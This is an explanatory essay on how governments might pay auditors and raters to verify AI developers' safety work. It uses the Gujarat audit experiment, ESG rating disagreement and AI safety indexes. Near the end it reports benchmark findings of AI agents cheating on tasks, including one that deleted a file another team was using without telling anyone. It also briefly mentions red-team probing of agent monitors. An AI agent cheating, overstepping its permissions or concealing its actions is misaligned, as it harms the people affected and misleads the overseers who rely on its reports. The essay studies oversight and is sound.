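The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit based on three visits to measure air and water pollution. Each plant hired its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant there, would have cost about 40,000,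 so auditors were apparently skipping many of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire private auditors of this kind. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

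| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | One round near the end, which auditors did not expect | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning |

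In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

The rechecks found that 29% of the readings in ordinary audits, across all pollutants, falsely showed compliance. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of ordinary plants were above the legal limit, but the rechecks put the share at 59%. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range. A figure just under the limit passes without attracting attention, and an auditor can write it down without measuring anything.

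Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors cannot fully explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. The size of the fall depends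 partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although other samples from the same plants suggest that those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not run a randomised comparison of auditors with and without it.

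Governments would find AI audits harder to recheck than the Gujarat audits. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument measures whether researchers searched hard for deception. There are also few AI audits to sample. If six developers are each audited once a year, rechecking 20% means repeating about one audit annually. Rechecking individual findings, such as 40 of the 200 factual statements in a report, would be more useful. A government could also arrange with a developer's senior managers to plant false entries in the company's records and see whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes a contract along these lines.

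Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Its regulator was also willing to act on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

### What auditors of AI companies would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how managers make decisions about safety. Auditors would interview staff and examine the models' internal workings, the training process, records of management decisions, and how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with this access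 at OpenAI could have checked how much computing power its superintelligence team received, but would still have had to decide what the promised 20% meant.

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by depth on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 would require still less trust in the company, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by it. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them feasible.

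A reward should depend on the audit's level as well as its verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer passes 95% of the time at either level, while a careless one passes 80% of the time at level 1 and 40% of the time at level 2. A regulator who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that a developer is careful at 54% after a pass at level 1 and at 70% after a pass at level 2. Because a pass at level 1 raises the estimate only slightly from 50%, a government might pay little or nothing for it.

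Developers change their models so often that an audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and any reward based on those findings would have to lapse too. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that supervises auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

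Like Apollo Research, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is similar to the work of the imaginary deception team, so outsiders can do at least some of that team's work if a company lets them in.

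A visit to OpenAI that summer shows how a developer can let evaluators in and still limit what they learn. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

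Embedded evaluators take up staff time that could go to other work, including safety work. They may accidentally come across trade secrets, or uncover something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and requiring them by contract to wait before taking certain other jobs. In return, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and control the text. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

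The paper favours continuous assessment, which would also make it harder for a company to tidy up before a visit. But evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

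### What Illinois and the White House have arranged

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but neither promise is law. Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report.

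The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. It bars each from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still risks losing next year's contract. That risk was the whole source of the conflict in the example of the $1 million client. The bill's audit section does not provide for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

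Illinois officials will also see less than the auditor does. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages before sending the report to the state, and the law gives the state no explicit right to the full version. If Illinois based rewards on these reports, it would be relying on documents edited by the developers it was paying.

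The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish.

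Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that company boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A board can force managers to respond to a bad report, but it mainly represents the company's owners, who would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Its review therefore cannot replace a regulator's.

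A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

### Paying private regulators to be careful

If the government pays the auditors, it has to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must use private regulators licensed by the government. A careful regulator spends 1 unit on better tools and staff and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless one spends nothing and detects none. The government cannot tell which regulators are careful, but companies know how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to work safely.

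The paper compares two ways of paying regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator receives a payment only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", every regulator receives the payment but loses it if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. The table shows a regulator's average profit when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Withdrawable payment: careful regulator | Withdrawable payment: careless regulator |
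|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The middle row shows why the bounty fails. Companies work safely under a careful regulator because they fear being caught, so the regulator earns no bounties to cover the cost of its tools. Regulators learn to stop spending on the tools, and companies then go back to working unsafely. With the withdrawable payment, a careful regulator keeps the 1.2 because its companies are safe, while a careless one loses it.

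A bounty can work for a while in a market where unsafe behaviour is common and companies have not yet adapted. In this example the bounty would have to exceed 1.67, because a careful regulator collects it only 60% of the time. Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty also gives regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided this problem, because auditors earned more for matching the recheck than for finding more pollution.

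The withdrawable payment works when careful checking would actually change what companies do, and when

payment > extra cost of being careful / (1 − p²),

where p is the chance that a careless regulator detects an unsafe company. With an extra cost of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if p is zero and 1.33 if p is 0.5. Even then, the bottom row of the table shows a weakness. Once companies are safe whatever the regulator does, carelessness earns 1.2 and care only 0.2, so regulators may relax and unsafe behaviour may return. A very large payment causes the opposite problem in the model, by sustaining strict regulation where the risks are low and society would prefer faster development.

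The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it instead finds out with probability d, a careless regulator whose companies are unsafe keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − d), which is less than the careful regulator's 0.2 only if d is above 83%. If the government discovers a quarter of the failures, the payment has to exceed 4 to make care worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently. That is hard when harms are rare or delayed. Making the regulator post a bond would increase what it stands to lose without increasing the payment.

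### Information from insiders

A government can also reward people who already know what a company did. Any of the eight researchers could tell a regulator whether the team stopped looking too early. If employees who handle the most serious risks report a danger or a violation, the Illinois bill protects them from retaliation. It also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The bill does not pay employees for reporting, and any fines go into a state fund.

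Some other US laws do pay whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, and the study could not count frauds that nobody exposed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards lead more employees to report fraud.

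An award would have to be large to persuade an AI researcher to risk a well-paid career. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so even a 30% share would come to only $300,000. The researcher would also need a violation to report, and stopping a search too early may not break any rule unless the developer's framework promised a thorough search.

A company may report its own violations if confessing costs less than waiting to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a lower penalty for companies that report themselves need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a violation carries a $3 million fine and the state detects one in ten. A company that keeps quiet pays $300,000 on average. If the fine for confessing is slightly below $300,000, the company does better to confess, and breaking the rule still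 costs almost as much as before. The state saves the expense of investigating companies that have confessed, and it learns of the problem while there may still be time to fix it.

A company can only report what it knows, and the discount for reporting has to be very large when detection is unlikely. Whistleblower awards would allow a smaller discount by making detection more likely. If they raised the chance of detection from 10% to 40%, the state could charge almost $1.2 million for a confession and companies would still come forward.

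## What ESG ratings show about scoring companies

A rating condenses many findings about a company into a single score. A government could reward AI developers for good ratings, much as investors already reward companies for good environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. ESG ratings cover matters such as how much a company pollutes, how it treats its workers and whether its board supervises its managers. Outsiders see little of this conduct directly, so raters base their scores on company reports, official filings, news stories, questionnaires and estimates.

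*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion had promised to take ESG information into account. ESG ratings are therefore the closest large-scale parallel to rewarding AI safety effort, since they try to reward conduct that outsiders can hardly observe. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but nobody assigned ESG ratings that way, so the ratings are not a strict experiment. The rewards also come from investors, who may care about different things than a government does.

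### How much raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared how six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) scored the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For governance alone, it averaged only 0.30.

An earlier working paper found an average correlation of 0.61 among five raters, according to MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*. The published version adds MSCI, which agrees with the others less than most do, and that probably explains much of the drop. Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, agree with each other far more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between them at 0.99, while MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative's *The Aggregate Confusion Project* gives 0.92.

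With a correlation of 0.54, two raters can still disagree widely about a single company. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in six of the companies that one rater places 1.5 standard deviations above average, among its best, would be below average according to a second rater. Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020), in an earlier version of *Aggregate Confusion*, found that all six raters placed only 15 of the same companies in their top fifth, although a fifth of the sample is 184 companies.

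### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree because they consider different subjects (scope), assess the same subject differently (measurement), or give the same subjects different importance (weight). In the invented example below, four raters score one company out of 100. Rater A gives the company 80 for labour practices, judged by staff turnover, and 40 for water use, and counts the two equally. Each of the other raters differs from A in one respect.

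| Rater | Difference from rater A | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | (80 + 40) / 2 | 60 |
| B | Scope: also scores lobbying, at 30 | (80 + 40 + 30) / 3 | 50 |
| C | Measurement: judges labour practices by court cases, and scores them 50 | (50 + 40) / 2 | 45 |
| D | Weight: counts water for 80% and labour for 20% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 | 48 |

Real ratings differ in all three respects at once, and the six raters organise their data in incompatible ways. Refinitiv used 282 indicators and Moody's ESG used 38. Berg and colleagues therefore sorted all 709 indicators into 64 common categories, creating a category whenever indicators from at least two raters described the same thing. The "Water" category, for example, has 11 indicators, including Refinitiv's for water recycling and MSCI's for managing water shortages. To get a rater's score for a company in a category, they averaged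 that rater's indicators in the category.

Next they estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. Simple weighted sums accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. With the weights known, the difference between raters a and b over one company splits into three parts:

difference = scope + measurement + weight.

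The scope part comes from the categories that only one of them covers. For the categories they share, let Ca and Cb be their scores, wa and wb their own weights, and w a compromise set of weights fitted to both raters together. Then, adding up over the shared categories,

measurement = (Ca − Cb) · w

weight = Ca · (wa − w) − Cb · (wb − w).

The measurement part is the disagreement that would remain if both raters covered the same subjects and weighted them identically.

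For example, Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52 standard deviations above the average, while KLD rated it 1.10 below. The gap calculated from the estimated weights is 1.60, with 0.41 from scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. Different scores for executive pay alone accounted for about a third of the gap.

Across all pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. The split varied by pair. Scope contributed 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, while measurement contributed 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. Using categories drawn up by an accounting standards body raised measurement's average share to 60%. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement, so the exact split is less certain than the finding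 that weight matters little.

If ESG raters agreed on how to weight each subject, very little of their disagreement would disappear. Agreeing on which subjects to cover would remove more, but they would still score the same subjects differently. They did not fully agree even on facts that anyone can look up. Two raters' scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's ESG's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

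Someone rating AI companies would face the same choices. For example, two raters could both score "work on deception" and still disagree, because one counts the test situations that the team of eight wrote and the other reads the transcripts.

### The rater effect

Some of the disagreement over measurement follows a pattern. A rater that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others too. Berg and colleagues call this the *rater effect*, and psychologists know it as the halo effect.

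The paper measures the rater effect by analyzing what explains scores in the categories that all six raters cover. Knowing only the company explains 22% of the variation. Knowing the category as well raises this to 47%, since a company can be good at saving water and bad at product safety. Adding each rater's general view of each company raises it to 62%, and this increase of 15 percentage points is the rater effect.

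One possible cause is that raters usually divide the work by company, so the same analyst judges a company's water use, human rights record and executive pay. An analyst who thinks well of the company may give it the benefit of the doubt on each of them. Another possible cause, which S&P Global suggested to Berg and colleagues, is that some raters will not give a company a good score on an indicator if it leaves the corresponding question unanswered. A company that answers every question then scores better across the indicators.

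The rater effect means that a long list of separate scores may contain less information than it appears to. A tenth of S&P Global's categories were enough to reproduce 75% of the variation in its overall ratings. For MSCI, a tenth reproduced only 13%, so the problem is worse for some raters than others.

A government that rated AI developers could reduce the effect by dividing the work by subject, with one examiner judging every developer's work on deception and another judging every developer's protection against theft. Examiners could also read the transcripts without knowing which company they came from, though a model's style might reveal it.

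### What disputed scores do to incentives

Berg and colleagues expect disagreement between raters to discourage companies from improving, because they get mixed signals about which actions investors will value. The size of this effect depends on how the reward works.

If all raters are equally good and differ only by chance, a correlation of 0.54 means that 46% of the variation in each rating is error, with a standard deviation of about 0.68. If a government paid $20 million to any company whose rating reached a cut-off, a company whose true performance was 0.34 standard deviations below the cut-off would have a 31% chance of qualifying. Improving to 0.34 above it would raise that chance to 69%, so the improvement would be worth $7.7 million to the company. If ratings agreed as closely as credit ratings do, the same improvement would be worth nearly the full $20 million.

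A payment that rose steadily with the rating would avoid this loss for a company that does not mind risk, because chance errors cancel on average. But much of the disagreement among raters isn't due to chance, and it leads to the distortion that Baker described. For example, a company that reduces staff turnover gains nothing from a rater that counts court cases, however the government arranges the payment.

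Averaging over several raters reduces the error. Under the same assumptions, the average of six ratings would be 88% signal, compared with 54% for one. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful because they all draw on the same company reports. Raters also differ in quality. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) studied seven raters and 1,297 companies between 2015 and 2020 and found an average correlation of only 0.36 between raters. It treated the part of a rating that other raters' scores could predict as signal. Noise-to-signal ratios ranged from 24% for the cleanest rating to 98.5% for the noisiest. After MSCI's ratings were corrected for noise, 46% of the companies in its top or bottom fifth moved out of that fifth. A simple average did worse than the paper's method in simulations, because it gives the noisiest and cleanest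 raters equal weight.

When ESG raters disagree, a company can also quote its most flattering published score. With credit ratings, companies pay the raters, so a company can shop for the one that offers the best grade. *Aggregate Confusion* argues that this kind of shopping does not arise with ESG ratings, because investors pay for them. The conflict of interest that company-paid auditors face is therefore weaker for ESG raters.

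A carelessly designed reward would pay companies for that habit. If a government rewarded every company that any one of six raters placed in its top fifth, about half of all companies would qualify, assuming normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.54 between each pair of raters. By the same calculation, around 20 of the 924 companies would be in the top fifth for all six raters, close to the 15 that Berg and colleagues counted. Requiring all six would stop companies from shopping for a favorable rater, but nearly every company would then be too far from qualifying to try. The government would do better to choose the rater itself or use a weighted average of the scores.

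Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on a single rating may work on what that rating covers and neglect the rest. An overall score also lets companies offset a low score in one subject with a high score in another. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ staff. If it treated women worse and LGBTQ+ staff better until both scores were 40, its rating, the average of the two, would still be 40. Most people would object to this trade, but ratings built as weighted sums permit it. In the same way, a developer could offset weaker protection against theft with better results on deception. A minimum score in each subject would prevent this.

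### Whether ratings reward conduct or paperwork

Greenwashing works best when a rating depends more on what a company publishes than on what it does. The weights that Berg and colleagues estimated give some idea of how much this was true of ratings in 2014. The table shows the weights for Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, which both scored companies' greenhouse gas policies separately from their emissions. A weight of 0.1 means that a company one standard deviation better in that category has an overall rating 0.1 standard deviations higher, all else equal.

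| Category | Sustainalytics | Refinitiv |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reporting | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Greenhouse gas policies | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| Toxic spills | 0 | 0.001 |
| Environmental fines | 0 | 0 |

Both raters gave more weight to greenhouse gas policies than to the emissions themselves, and more still to the quality of reporting. KLD, the only other rater that recorded environmental fines, also gave them no weight. But it gave toxic spills a weight of 0.113 and reporting quality no weight, so raters do not have to favour reporting over outcomes.

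The table probably understates how seriously raters take fines and spills. If few companies have any, the category explains little of the overall variation in ratings, so its estimated weight is small even if the rater penalizes each offender heavily. A policy may also lead to lower emissions later. A full test of greenwashing would have to compare ratings with what companies did afterward, and Berg and colleagues did not do this. Their estimates show that a company could raise some ratings by publishing more, but not how many companies with good ratings behave badly.

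Even figures about conduct can mislead. *The Signal in the Noise* imagines a small town in Oregon that gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant with no spare capacity. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and buys the plant's whole output at a premium, so the town has to buy power from a coal plant. Amazon can report zero emissions for the site, although its arrival caused all the extra pollution. This is the problem of additionality again, and ordinary carbon accounts do not capture it. An AI developer could do something similar by moving its best safety researchers onto the model that raters examine and leaving the others to work on its internal models.

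Many of the figures are also estimates. Reporting and checking of carbon emissions have mostly been voluntary. Berg, Jay and colleagues report that the data firm TruCost had estimated 80% of its figures for emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, and about 95% of its figures for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain. When an estimate is based on what similar companies emit, a company that emits less than they do gets no credit for it.

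Berg, Jay and colleagues still think that ESG ratings are worth having. Once corrected for noise, the ratings have a clear positive relationship with stock returns over the period studied, which would be unlikely if they were meaningless. This makes them useful to investors but does not show that they measure good conduct. The researchers also warn that if a regulator focused on one easy statistic, such as the share of women in management, companies could "hit the target, but miss the point" by promoting women while continuing to mistreat them.

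### Regulating the raters or the disclosures

Governments have begun to regulate ESG raters directly. The European Union's regulation took effect on 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, medium and large raters had to give notice by 2 August that they meant to continue, then apply for authorisation by 2 November. Those that did both may keep operating until ESMA decides on their applications. Small raters, which have at most 50 employees and €10 million in turnover, can choose lighter rules for three years.

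After the November deadline, third parties may not distribute a rating unless the rater has applied, or registered as small, and appears on ESMA's register (ESMA, 2026, *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties*). For now, being on the register does not mean that ESMA has approved a rater's work. Further EU rules published in July specify what raters must disclose and how they must separate rating from their other business (A&O Shearman, 2026, *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*). India already licenses raters. Britain's regulator published final rules on 3 November 2026, but they do not take effect until 29 June 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*).

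A regulator that licenses raters can revoke the license of one that sells advice to the companies it scores or hides how it reaches its scores. Customers cannot make a comparable threat. Disclosure rules also let buyers see whether companies score well for cutting emissions or for having policies about emissions.

In a commentary for the London School of Economics, Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues argue that regulators have borrowed these rules from credit rating, where they make more sense. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default, and anyone can later check whether it did. An ESG rating predicts no single event, so nobody can test it this way. Raters also disagree partly because some of their customers care about a company's effect on the climate, while others care about the climate's effect on the company. A flawed ESG rating may lead to some bad investments, but it is unlikely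 to bring down banks, as worthless top-rated assets did in 2008.

Opponents of licensing ESG raters would rather improve what companies disclose. If companies published standard figures that auditors could check, investors could form their own judgements. Raters would still have to be open about their methods and conflicts of interest under existing securities law and voluntary codes. Licensing can also do harm. After India introduced strict rules, several established global raters left the market, and investors had fewer views to choose from.

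Berg, Jay and colleagues mostly agree. They oppose standardising the ratings, since that would lock in a flawed measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They want company disclosures to be standardised, so that raters work from the same facts and differ only in their opinions. But they want regulators to promote a shared set of categories and require raters to be open about their methods.

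Measurement accounts for 56% of the disagreement among raters, which supports the case for better disclosure. When companies publish nothing on a subject, raters use whatever substitutes they can find. Standard disclosure would not help, however, with conduct that companies conceal or never record. The 56% share also weakens the claim that raters disagree because they serve different customers. Differences in customers' values should appear mainly in scope and weight, which together account for 44%, and they cannot explain why raters disagree about who chairs a board.

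AI safety ratings would fall between credit ratings and ESG ratings. A safety rating could in principle predict a definite outcome, such as whether a developer's model causes a catastrophe, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the rating within a useful time. Close agreement between raters would not show that their ratings were accurate either, since credit raters agreed almost perfectly and were still badly wrong about the assets that failed in 2008.

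The argument for lighter regulation also depends on how investors use ESG ratings. Kumar and colleagues point out that a rating is usually one consideration among many and does not by itself decide who may invest in a company. If a government paid $20 million for a good safety rating, the rating alone would decide the payment. The government would then have as much reason to vet the raters as Gujarat had to vet its auditors, and the raters would still need better disclosures. Without results from a common test, two raters of the same developer would each have to find substitutes for the missing figures.

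## Whether AI safety ratings agree with one another

Nonprofits, universities and testing firms now rate AI companies on safety. Some raters grade a whole company, including its policies and management, while others grade how particular models behave. Like ESG raters, they can disagree because they assess different things, measure the same thing differently, or give it different weight. AI ratings also go out of date faster than ESG ratings, so two raters may disagree only because they assessed the same company or model in different months.

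### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The broadest company rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition, published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

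The institute's staff first collected evidence on each indicator, up to 3 June. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the models it uses internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not.

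Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies a letter grade in each domain they knew well. The institute set no weights within a domain, so each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0), averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33.

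The institute publishes average grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential. This makes it harder for a company to pressure an individual expert, but it also hides how much the experts disagree. An average of C could come from two Cs or from a B and a D. The published comments show at least one disagreement, over companies with hardly any record on whistleblowing. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

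### What the other raters count

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest, with 35%, and no company was rated better than "weak". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which builds on a method by Campos and colleagues, breaks such a rating into 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion, 780 judgements in all, a breakdown that the Future of Life Institute's experts do not provide. A company that disputes its rating can therefore see which judgement to challenge.

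Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 facts a developer discloses about topics such as its training data and computing power. A narrower tracker follows the promises companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

Two ratings of models appeared in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which uses common tricks to get past refusals. So far it covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, but not deception, bias or privacy. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped draw up the list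 of risks published alongside the index.

Gray Swan, an AI security firm, writes the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* itself and keeps the questions private. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and testers run each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

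Cheating of this kind may be relevant to catastrophic risk. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an Anthropic study which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Where the ratings agree and disagree

The table shows the five companies for which SaferAI's 2025 scores can be compared with the Future of Life Institute's grades. The last column gives the share of runs in which a company's agents cheated, so lower is better.

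| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | SaferAI | Gray Swan, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 22% | No figure |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

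The companies rank in almost the same order in the first and third columns of scores, with only Google DeepMind and Meta trading places. The rank correlation is 0.9, much higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters. With five companies, two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 4% of the time.

However, the raters are not independent. SaferAI supplied the institute's evidence on safety frameworks, and the institute's experts graded that domain using SaferAI's indicators, so some of the agreement must come from this overlap. The five companies also differ a great deal, and raters can agree that Anthropic does more than xAI more easily than they can rank two similar companies.

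Raters who rank companies in the same order may still give them different scores. Anthropic's B− for its framework is worth 2.7 out of 4.3, or 63% of the maximum, while SaferAI gave it 35%. A government that paid every company scoring above 50% would pay Anthropic if it used the first rating, but would pay no company if it used SaferAI's.

Gray Swan's results broadly fit the same pattern, and so does *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much harder to break than Google's and xAI's. For the four companies they share, the rank correlation between Gray Swan and the institute's overall score is 0.8 if Gemini 4 Neon represents Google and 0.6 if Gemini 3.8 Flash does. Neither number is strong evidence, since two unrelated rankings of four companies reach 0.8 or higher one time in six. A government that rewarded companies for their models' behaviour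 would have to say which models count, or a company could submit its best one.

The ratings disagree most sharply about IBM. It scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the transparency index, while xAI scored 14. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published policies of twelve developers, including xAI but not IBM, even though IBM was among the companies that made the Seoul promises.

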